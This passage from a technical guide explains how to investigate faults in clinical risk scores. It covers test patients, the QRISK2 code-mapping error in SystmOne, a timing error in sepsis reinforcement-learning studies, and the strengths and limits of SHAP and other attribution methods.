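A replay covers only the patients a hospital has had. To test other combinations, the analyst can enter invented patients into a test copy of the record system and compare their scores with answers worked out beforehand. For the ward score, the example patient should get 8.3%. With a lactate of 4.0 the score should be 19.8%, and with chronic lung disease it should be 5.8%. Other test patients should cover a blank result, a value just above the limit, and each code a doctor might use for chronic lung disease, because testing only the most common code would miss an error in a rare one.

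Some test patients should be ill enough to set off an alert. Staff soon complain when there are too many alerts, but *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that alerts that fail to fire can go undetected for long periods.

It helps to enter the same test patient twice, once through the record system and once directly into the model. If only the first score is wrong, the fault is somewhere between the record and the model.

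When two hospitals run the same model, it is even quicker to compare the median and the share of missing values for each input between them. Seeing a median creatinine of 1.0 at hospital A and 88 at hospital B would have solved Puzzle A without a replay. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the hospitals may treat different kinds of patients.

The analyst can also plot each input week by week and mark the dates of software changes. A sudden jump on the day of an upgrade suggests a bug, while a slow drift more often reflects changes in patients or their care. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar faults recurring across organisations. Common difficulties included updates to code sets, software upgrades and moves between computer systems. The timeline should also include changes in policy and working practice, which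 *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists as causes of malfunctions.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, give two examples of such jumps. When American insurers and hospitals moved to a new edition of the standard list of diagnoses, the frequency of one in six diagnosis categories in insurance claims immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. A model that used those categories would have received different data even though the patients had not changed. In the second example, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its data management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The researchers restored the model's performance by changing how they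 prepared the inputs. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals review the mapping of every input before a new record system goes live and watch the inputs and outputs closely afterwards.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the data source changes at the same time as the patients. Ötles and colleagues could separate the two effects because they had scores from both sources for the later year:

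| Patients | Data source | Ranking accuracy (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Ranking accuracy fell between the first and last rows, apparently because of the switch to live data rather than the pandemic. On warehouse data, the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, and the fall appeared only with the live data. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), worsened mostly with the change of year. The differences in ranking were small enough to be due to chance, so the method is more useful here than the particular result.

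### QRISK2 in SystmOne

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British GPs use it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. It is available online and inside GPs' record systems, including SystmOne, made by the company TPP. In April 2016, TPP found that the SystmOne version had been misreading some patients' records, in some cases since 2009.

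GPs record diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used a set called Read 2 and SystmOne used another called CTV3, so TPP needed a mapping between them. TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before integration and that errors in the mapping made the problem worse (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). If a patient's diagnosis has no match, a calculator treats the patient as not having the disease and the score may be too low. A match to the wrong disease can make the score too high. Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices confirmed that there were errors in both directions (MHRA, 2016).

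The best evidence of where the fault lay is a letter from NHS England to GPs, which Pulse's *In full* reproduces. Scores could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients at risk. The mapping errors did not affect the score if a GP cleared the same calculator and typed in the details by hand, or used the online version. The formula and the calculator inside SystmOne therefore worked, and the fault had to be in the step that turned codes in the record into entries in the calculator. Any practice could have found this by scoring a few patients both from the record and by hand.

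The tool stayed in use for some time after the first signs of trouble. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for months. On 29 April, practices received lists of patients whose risk might be wrong, but the lists covered only scores since October 2015. In May the MHRA directed TPP to disable the calculator, and an error message sent GPs to the online version instead. The regulator also began to investigate whether other tools in SystmOne had the same problem, and whether this one should have stayed active for so long. Both questions are worth asking after any mapping error, the first because several tools may share one mapping.

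TPP then created new mappings with help from the MHRA and the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which ran the NHS's data systems. According to TPP, the tool passed an external validation before GPs could use it again, and by 9 June the MHRA had confirmed that the problem was fixed.

TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. NHS England used the same figure of 100 for the records an average practice might need to review, so the count may leave out patients whose scores were wrong but whose treatment was unaffected. The first lists had contained only about 20 patients per practice, according to Pulse. An investigator estimating the damage should therefore count from the date the faulty code went into use, rather than the date people started looking.

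Tests suggested that the average error was fairly small. The danger was to patients whose correct score fell on the other side of a treatment threshold. Since 2014, national guidance had recommended offering statins above a ten-year risk of 10% if changes in lifestyle were not enough. Before that, the threshold had been 20%, which was also the level at which people with mildly raised blood pressure should get drugs for it. NHS England asked GPs to review four groups, in this order:

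1. Patients not on statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more, together with those not on statins who had scored below 20% but had a condition that calls for statins anyway.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had been below 10% and was now between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients on statins whose score had been 10% or more and was now below 10%.
4. Patients with high blood pressure, but no drugs for it, whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more.

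The order put missed statin treatment ahead of possibly unnecessary treatment. The third group was also the hardest to advise. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a low new score did not prove the patient had never needed them. The letter suggested telling these patients that nobody knew what their untreated score would be. They could stay on the drug or try stopping it, with a new score every year.

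SystmOne calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data, so they were not a replay test. A patient first scored in 2009 was seven years older by 2016 and might have developed other illnesses. The difference between the old and new scores therefore combined the effect of the bug with real changes in the patient. The current score is the right one for deciding on treatment, but to isolate the bug's effect, TPP would have had to score the 2009 data twice, with the old mapping and with the new one.

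TPP expected little extra work for GPs, since staff could check most records without seeing the patient. GP leaders disagreed. Grant Ingrams, of the British GPs' committee on IT, told Pulse that rerunning the score would be quick, but any patient whose original treatment decision had been affected would need a consultation.

### A bug that training turns into a pattern

Replaying a deployed system cannot reveal a bug that had its effect before the system was built. The clearest example comes from research on treating sepsis with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from past sequences of decisions which action tends to lead to the best outcome. In May 2026, Emory University described a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* in which its computer scientist Shengpu Tang and colleagues found a timing error in most of this research.

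The studies divide each patient's stay into windows of equal length. For each window, the researchers calculate the patient's state (a summary of vital signs and test results) and the action (the fluids and drugs that staff gave). The program learns from pairs of states and actions. In the flawed studies, the state and the action in each pair came from the same window. Because the state summarizes the whole window, it can include measurements taken after the treatment, which may reflect the treatment's effects.

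Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at half past eight, which is dangerously low. A doctor starts a strong drug at nine, and later readings are 75 and 80. The average reading from eight to noon is 70. The training data now pair the drug with a pressure of 70, although the doctor was reacting to 55. A program that learns from many such pairs will connect the drug with the wrong blood pressures. An investigator looking only at the finished model would see an input with an odd weight and no error in the live software.

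The correction is to pair each state with the action in the next window. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) define the state using information up to the end of window k, and the action as the treatment during window k + 1. In the example, the readings from eight to noon would go with the treatment from noon to four. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* uses the same alignment with daily windows. These start at six in the morning because most ward rounds take place soon afterwards, so each window ends close to when doctors make their decisions.

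Tang and colleagues found the error in 80% of the papers they examined on sepsis treatment, including their own earlier work. According to Emory University, models with the error would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. The researchers had not noticed because they had prepared their test data the same way as their training data, so models that had learned from misaligned pairs did well when tested on more of them. In simulations based on real clinical data, models with the error made no difference to deaths, while corrected models reduced them by 8–10%. A simulated reduction is no substitute for a trial in patients, but the timing error is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on the simulation.

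Independent work on insulin supports the warning about test data. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained models on records from a simulator of 30 virtual patients with diabetes, then let the models treat those patients. All the models trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Yet evaluations on records divided into two-hour or four-hour windows predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved.

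Frost and colleagues also found that the correction can reverse the order of events. Among real intensive-care patients, they picked out cases where staff measured blood glucose and then adjusted the insulin within the same window. With the corrected alignment, over 70% of these pairs came out in the wrong order, so the glucose reading that had prompted the change appeared to be its result. The problem was worse with longer windows, and 11 of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used four-hour windows. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions instead of dividing the record into windows.

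Replaying the live system would show nothing wrong with a model like this, because the inputs would match the record and the recomputed recommendation would match the logged one. The analyst instead has to rebuild a sample of rows from the training table using the original records, noting for each row the time of the decision or prediction and when each input became available. Any input that became available after the decision or prediction is an error, which in a risk model is one form of leakage. The test data need the same check, and somebody other than the original programmer should write the code for it.

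Puzzle B needs this second kind of replay because the negative weight for chronic lung disease is in the model file. Suppose the vendor draws 200 rows at random from its training table and asks two clinicians to read the original notes. They find that the lung disease entries, the other inputs and the recorded outcomes are right in nearly every row. The few mistakes are as common among patients who deteriorated as among those who did not, so a coding error in the training table is unlikely to explain why lung disease lowers the score.

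## Measuring what each input does to the score

A reader can see from the invented ward score's coefficients that chronic lung disease lowers the log-odds by 0.38. A boosted-tree model or a neural network has no single coefficient for each input, so an investigator has to run it on many patients' data and measure how the output changes. The methods for doing this measure different things, so one can rank an input first while another gives it zero, even when both calculations are correct.

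It helps to decide which question to answer before choosing the software. "Does the model need lactate to be accurate?" is about a whole group of patients and their outcomes. "Why did this patient score 40%?" is about one patient, and answering it requires specifying whom the patient is being compared with.

### Reading an additive model

A model is additive if it computes a separate term for each input and adds them up:

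log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each term is a coefficient times a value in logistic regression, and can be a curve in a generalised additive model. In either model, the analyst only has to plot the terms to see exactly what each input does to the log-odds, because an input such as creatinine affects the log-odds only through its own term. In an additive model of deaths from pneumonia, for example, the surprising asthma term is visible in the plot.

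The plot should cover the values the live system receives as well as those in the training data. On a plot of the ward score's creatinine term, hospital B's live values would all fall on the flat part above the limit of 10.

### Shuffling an input

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The analyst measures the model's accuracy on patients whose outcomes are known, then shuffles that input's values among the patients and measures the accuracy again.

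importance of input j = accuracy on the real data − average accuracy over K shuffles of column j

If shuffling the lactate values lowers the chance of ranking a sicker patient higher from 0.80 to 0.74, lactate's importance is 0.06. The model isn't retrained, so each shuffle takes one run through the data. Shuffling each of eCARTv5's 97 inputs ten times would take 970 runs.

The result doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the score, and it can miss an input that distorts every score. At hospital B, the formula turns almost every live creatinine value into 10, so shuffling the column changes nothing. Creatinine's importance there is zero, although the bug adds about 3.6 to the average patient's log-odds.

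### Average and individual curves

Partial dependence is the model's average output when the analyst sets one input to a chosen value v for every patient and leaves the other inputs alone:

PD_j(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other inputs of patient i), summed over n patients

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. With 20 values and 1,000 patients, the curve requires 20,000 predictions but no outcome data. Individual curves plot the same predictions separately for each patient instead of averaging them.

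The average curve can hide effects that differ between patients. The invented tree adds 0.3 to the log-odds if respiratory rate is above 24 and lactate is above 2, and otherwise subtracts 0.1. For patients with a respiratory rate above 24, the individual curves jump by 0.4 when lactate passes 2, and everyone else's stay flat. If 10% of patients breathe that fast, the average curve rises by only 0.04, which someone might dismiss as noise. If an input raised the score in half the patients and lowered it equally in the other half, the average curve would be flat.

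It is best to draw the curves on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, lung disease would appear to interact with the other inputs when it does not, because it would lower the ward score more for some patients than for others.

Both kinds of curve can include patients who could not exist. For example, changing systolic blood pressure to 90 in a patient whose diastolic pressure is 100 makes the diastolic pressure higher than the systolic. The model will still produce a score, but nothing in its training data constrained it. Analysts should mark the range in which real patients with similar inputs occur and distrust the curve outside it.

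### SHAP values

SHAP values explain one prediction by dividing it among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the formula with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the extra profit they bring in, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there.

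For a model with a set D of d inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the patient's own values and the rest take values from background data, which is data from the patients the analyst is comparing this one with. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

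In the small tree, the patient has a respiratory rate of 28 and a lactate of 3, which gives an output of 0.3. The background is a single patient with a rate of 18 and a lactate of 1, which gives −0.1. Changing the background patient's rate to 28 has no effect while lactate is still 1. Then changing lactate to 3 raises the output by 0.4. In this order the whole increase is credited to lactate, and in the opposite order it is credited to respiratory rate. Averaging the two orders gives each input a SHAP value of +0.2. Software can also calculate SHAP interaction values, which *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* uses to split up the single figure for each input. Here they would assign the whole 0.4 to the pair.

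The computation needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Five inputs have 32 subsets, but the 97 inputs of eCARTv5 have about 1.6 × 10²⁹. KernelSHAP, a general method, therefore uses a sample of subsets, which makes it slow and its results slightly random. TreeSHAP is a faster method that gives exact results for boosted trees, and *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* recommends it for that reason.

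SHAP values are popular partly because of a proof that no other way of dividing up a prediction has all three of these properties: the values add up to the difference between the patient's output and the background average, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value does not fall if a change to the model makes its contribution at least as large in every subset. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v(S) as given. It doesn't specify how to fill in the missing inputs, and that choice can change the SHAP values completely.

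### Background data and the creatinine bug

For a linear model, the long formula shrinks to a short one, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give for SHAP values that draw the missing inputs from the background without regard to the others:

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model, an input's contribution to the score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background mean. For logistic regression, this holds only on the log-odds scale.

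The example patient at hospital B has a creatinine of 88.4, which counts as 10. In this example, the vendor's training patients have an average respiratory rate of 18, lactate of 1.8, creatinine of 1.1 and age of 65, and 15% have chronic lung disease. Hospital B's patients are the same, except that the missing unit conversion has pushed all their creatinine values to the limit of 10.

| | Panel beside the score | SHAP, against training patients | SHAP, against hospital B's patients |
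|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.00 | −2.87 | +0.69 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Lactate | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Creatinine | +4.00 | +3.56 | 0 |
| Age | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Total log-odds | +1.20 | +1.20 | +1.20 |

Creatinine contributes 0.40 × (10 − 1.1) = +3.56 when the patient is compared with the training patients, far more than any other input. Compared with hospital B's own patients, it contributes 0.40 × (10 − 10) = 0, for this patient and for everyone else there. All three columns are correct, and each adds up to the same log-odds. In the last column, the bug's effect is included in the starting value, where few people would look for it.

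A background used to find faults should come from the training data or from a site that works normally. Many hospitals would choose their own recent patients instead, because they seem the most relevant. That background helps explain why one patient scores higher than another, but it hides any fault that affects everyone. Running the analysis with both backgrounds is better still. For creatinine, the two results differ by 0.40 × (10 − 1.1) for every patient, which shows that the whole hospital's values have shifted.

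The panel also has a hidden background. Because it shows the raw terms of the formula, it in effect compares each patient with somebody whose creatinine is zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues show that the choice of zero can be arbitrary. In their linear model, a man's sex contributes nothing to the prediction if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, although his prediction is the same either way. If each patient is compared with the average instead, the coding no longer affects the contribution.

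Attributions against a fixed background can also be used to monitor a model before any outcomes are known, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes. If both invented hospitals used the training patients as background, creatinine's average SHAP value would be near zero at hospital A and 3.56 at hospital B.

### Inputs that share credit

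Chen, Janizek and colleagues distinguish two ways of filling in the missing inputs. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background patients regardless of the inputs already in place, while conditional SHAP draws them from patients who resemble this one on those inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined their values in the conditional way but suggested the simpler interventional calculation in practice, so a chart labeled "SHAP" could show either.

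The difference matters most for an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only lactate, which has a correlation of 0.6 with respiratory rate. A patient is one standard deviation above average on both, and the lactate term adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Interventional SHAP assigns 1.0 to lactate and 0 to respiratory rate. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.7 to lactate and 0.3 to respiratory rate. When respiratory rate is revealed first, it raises the expected lactate by 0.6 of a standard deviation, so it gets 0.6. When lactate is revealed first, respiratory rate gets 0 because lactate is already known. Its value of 0.3 is the average over the two orders.

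The same thing happened in real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist measurement. They left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use. An investigator who saw only the conditional chart might have thought the model used body mass index.

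Each version of SHAP suits a different question. In a model of loan defaults, the team set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking identified more of the 40. Interventional SHAP therefore suits a fault investigation, where the usual question is what the model does with its inputs. Conditional SHAP can help to show whether a model is indirectly using an excluded input, such as ethnicity, through inputs correlated with it, though checking the correlations directly may be simpler. Conditional SHAP is also harder to calculate, because the analyst has to estimate how all the inputs depend on one another.

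Shuffling correlated inputs one at a time can understate their importance, even when the model uses both. Urea and creatinine, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. If a model relies on them equally, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so each looks only moderately important. Shuffling both together shows how much the model depends on kidney function. Inputs can be grouped the same way for SHAP. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent even some very simple functions of one correlated group, but scores for groups can.

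Retraining may also change which inputs get the credit. If a penalty has left only one of several similar inputs in the model, training on slightly different patients could keep a different one, with almost no change in accuracy. A vendor might then report that urea had replaced creatinine among the top five inputs, and a hospital might suspect a bug. To check, the vendor can retrain the model on, say, 20 random resamples of the patients and record the range of ranks for each input. A change of rank within that range needs no further explanation. If the attributions change while the model file and the background stay the same, the cause is the sampling in the calculation, and a larger sample should make the attributions more stable.

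### Suppressor variables

An input can have a large weight even though it is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls such an input a suppressor variable when it helps prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. Its example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model has to allow for the patient's age before it can tell whether a reading is unusually high.

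The formula for two correlated inputs from the discussion of clinicians' expectations gives the size of the effect. If the first input, here age, has no correlation with the outcome, r₁ is zero and its weight is −r₁₂ × r₂ / (1 − r₁₂²). With r₂ = 0.6 and r₁₂ = 0.7, the weight is −0.82. A clinician who sees this large negative weight might wrongly conclude that the model treats old age as protective or that somebody made a mistake.

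Haufe and colleagues list the methods that assign importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, permutation importance, partial dependence and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single patient. Reading the terms of an additive model has the same problem, because the formula includes the suppressor's weight. The usual test of an attribution is to remove a highly ranked input and see whether accuracy falls. This test doesn't catch the problem either, because, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes, removing a suppressor does lower accuracy.

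This objection does not rule out using the attribution to investigate a fault. The attribution correctly shows that changing the age input while holding blood pressure constant changes the score, but it isn't evidence about how age relates to the disease. A quick check is to calculate the input's association with the label, ignoring the other inputs. If that association is near zero while the weight is large, the input is probably a suppressor. If both are large but have opposite signs, as with the white cell count in the earlier example, the model is making the same adjustment, and the input also predicts the outcome by itself. Haufe and colleagues favour a method called Pattern, which similarly relates a fitted linear model to each input separately.

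### When two methods disagree

Different methods often give different lists of reasons for the same score. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed such lists to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The tool used hospital records to predict patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead, and it listed the three main factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. For another, both methods listed the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

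The clinicians were not much troubled by the disagreement, provided the alert was accurate. That is sensible at the bedside, but it means a hospital can't count on staff to report a panel that gives the wrong reasons. The researchers chose only cases where the prediction was right, so the interviews don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

When two methods disagree, an analyst can usually find the source by checking whether they used the same background data, output scale and way of filling in missing inputs. If these all match and their lists of inputs still differ, the methods are probably measuring different things, and the analyst can change the disputed input directly and rerun the model.

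### The impossibility result

A more serious objection is that some popular methods cannot reliably show whether slightly raising one of a particular patient's inputs would raise or lower the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves this.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output for the background patients. It is linear if, when a model is just a sum of separate terms, each input's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the model could take a wide range of shapes, as most neural networks can, and that some background patients lie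 outside the region of interest.

Under those conditions, take any two patterns of behaviour near the patient, such as "rises with lactate" and "falls with lactate". Somebody who sees only the attributions and has to say which pattern the model follows faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a right answer for each of the two patterns, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. A person who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would reach the same limit.

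A made-up model with one input, lactate, shows why. Half the background patients have a lactate of 1 and half have a lactate of 5. The patient being scored has a lactate of 2.

| Lactate | Output of model 1 | Output of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (the patient) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Background average | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of lactate | +1 | +1 |

With a single input, the SHAP value is the patient's output minus the background average, so both models give +1. But if the patient's lactate rises from 2 to 3, model 1's output rises and model 2's falls. The attribution depends on the model's output for patients with a lactate of 1 or 5, which is little help in predicting what happens between 2 and 3. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models can be built for any attribution and any two patterns.

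Worst cases need not be common, so they also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output changed. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. On the tabular data, simpler methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better. None of the datasets was clinical, and none of the models was a boosted tree. The result is a reason to check SHAP values on a hospital's model, but it doesn't show how often they would mislead there.

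In a linear model with a known background mean, an analyst can calculate an input's weight from its SHAP value, unless the patient's value for that input is exactly average. For very small changes to the inputs, the model's slope at the patient's values reliably predicts the change in output, where that slope exists. An analyst can also always change the inputs and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in a group of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false positives and catches over 90% of real effects, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs do.

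### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

Despite these problems, an attribution can be useful without being conclusive. It suggests where to look, and the analyst then tests the suggestion by changing the input. Haufe and colleagues are more sceptical, and come close to arguing that attribution should be abandoned for quality control. They argue that current methods don't solve any well-defined problem, and that nobody can interpret a model's behaviour without knowing how its training data arose.

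Checking a SHAP value in a hospital model takes little computation. To check a value of +3.56 for creatinine, the analyst replaces the creatinine reading of 10 with the training average of 1.1 and reruns the score. The log-odds fall from +1.20 to −2.36, a drop of exactly 3.56. The SHAP value and the change in the score always agree in a linear model, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains, but they may not in other models. In the small tree, lactate had a SHAP value of 0.2, but resetting it to 1 lowers the output by 0.4.

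When a model has many inputs, calculating attributions first helps to decide which pairs of inputs to change together. Testing one input at a time can miss effects that depend on two, and a model with 97 inputs has 4,656 pairs. For a model with five inputs, calculating attributions is often pointless because changing the inputs is so easy.

This defence can miss a problem that nobody suspects. Testing a false suspicion takes an hour, but an input with an attribution of zero may never be tested, and creatinine had an attribution of zero when measured against hospital B's own patients. The list for testing should therefore include every input the clinicians had firm written expectations about, as well as those that rank highly in the attributions.

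Before relying on a chart of attributions, an analyst can also test the method that produced it:

- Add the attributions to the background average. If the total is not the model's output, somebody has mixed up the scales or used the wrong model file.
- Repeat the calculation with a different background. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* recommends this for drug research, where correlated genes can swap importance in the same way as blood tests.
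- Add a column of random numbers to the training data and retrain. Any real input that ranks no higher than the random one is indistinguishable from noise.
- Plant a fault. Train a copy of the model on data containing a known error and see whether the method finds it.

### Planted faults and human readers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods would reveal them. For image models, an attribution is a map of the parts of the picture that the method credits for the model's output.

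In one test, researchers trained a model to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it got 97% right on pictures with no animal in them. The maps highlighted the background. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a map of the credit that the background earned alone. Against a stricter reference that gave all the credit to the background and spread it evenly, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

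Other faults were harder to see. The team trained a model with 10% of the labels wrong and compared its map for each mislabelled picture with the map from a model that had the right label. The maps were too alike to reveal the error, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99. A hospital that suspects wrong labels should read patient records instead of looking at attributions. In another test, some methods, though not SHAP, produced almost the same maps after the team replaced the learned parameters in a network's upper layers with random ones.

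Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for identifying dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Model | Median rating for each of the three methods |
|---|---|
| No fault | 4, 4, 3 |
| Learned the background | 2, 2, 3 |
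| Trained with wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mainly because of its wrong predictions, not the maps. They were less sure about the model that had learned the background, even though most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture. This is discouraging because attributions are most useful when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. The testers could judge a dog's breed themselves, and people who couldn't might have relied more on the maps.

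A larger experiment in 2023 tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues published it in *JAMA* as *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, which AHRQ PSNet summarised in 2024. The participants read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 231 of them saw a model's predictions alone, and 226 saw predictions with explanations, which were coloured maps on the chest X-rays.

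Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anybody aged 80 or over. Its maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the main results:

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
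|---|---|
| No model | About 73% |
| Accurate model, no explanation | 2.9 percentage points higher |
| Accurate model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |

The explanations did not offset the harm from the biased models. The clinicians' own knowledge did not protect them either, even when the map highlighted the patient's bones. Hospitals should therefore not treat displayed explanations as a safeguard against a badly weighted input. However, the trial used written cases and X-ray maps, and a reader has to work out that a highlighted bone stands for age. A list showing "age: +2.1" would be clearer, but the trial did not test one.

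Later evidence on maps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

The participants in these experiments viewed one case after another and could not change an input to see what happened. An investigator can do this, and also has the written expectations and more time.

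### Which method to use

For Puzzle B, a SHAP value adds little to the formula. With the training patients as the background, a patient with chronic lung disease gets −0.38 × (1 − 0.15) = −0.32, and one without it gets +0.06. Both values are the coefficient rescaled, and no choice of background will show why training made it negative.

| Question | Method | What it needs | Check before relying on it |
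|---|---|---|---|
| What does a linear or additive model do with this input? | Read the coefficient or curve | The model file | Mark the live values on the plot |
| Does the model's accuracy depend on this input? | Permutation importance | Patients with known outcomes | Shuffle correlated inputs together |
| How does the average score change as the input changes? | Partial dependence | Access to run the model | Look at the individual curves |
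| Would a different value change this patient's score? | Individual curve | Access to run the model | Keep to values that could occur with the other inputs |
| Why does this patient score higher than typical patients? | Interventional SHAP | A stated background | Repeat with another background, then change the input |
| Has an input shifted at one hospital? | Interventional SHAP with the same background at both sites | Inputs from both hospitals | Compare the raw values |
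| Could an excluded input be acting through others? | Conditional SHAP, or plain correlations | Data on the excluded input | Retrain without the inputs that go with it |
| Is the input itself related to the outcome? | Its association with the label, ignoring other inputs | Patients with known outcomes | Compare the sign with the model's weight |
| Why did training produce this weight? | None of these methods | The training data and knowledge of how patients were treated | Test each explanation on the records |

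## Auditing a model that can only be queried

Many hospitals buy a risk model without seeing its coefficients or training data. They send it a patient's data and get back a score. An analyst can still learn much about the model by sending data for invented patients and comparing the scores. However, the analyst cannot tell from these queries why training produced a pattern, because that depends on records only the vendor has.

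It is best to send the queries straight to the model, in the units the vendor specifies. Queries that go through the hospital's record system also test the data feed, so at hospital B the creatinine bug would look like a property of the model.

### Changing one input at a time

Twenty queries would be enough to work out the ward score's formula. The first describes an ordinary patient. Five more each change one input, and the resulting differences in log-odds give the five weights. Four queries then try a second value of each numerical input, to see whether its effect follows a straight line. The last ten each change a different pair of inputs. If changing both inputs shifts the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects, the two do not interact. The values tested should span everything the hospital's patients might have, because the analyst would miss the limit on creatinine unless one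 of the values was above 10.

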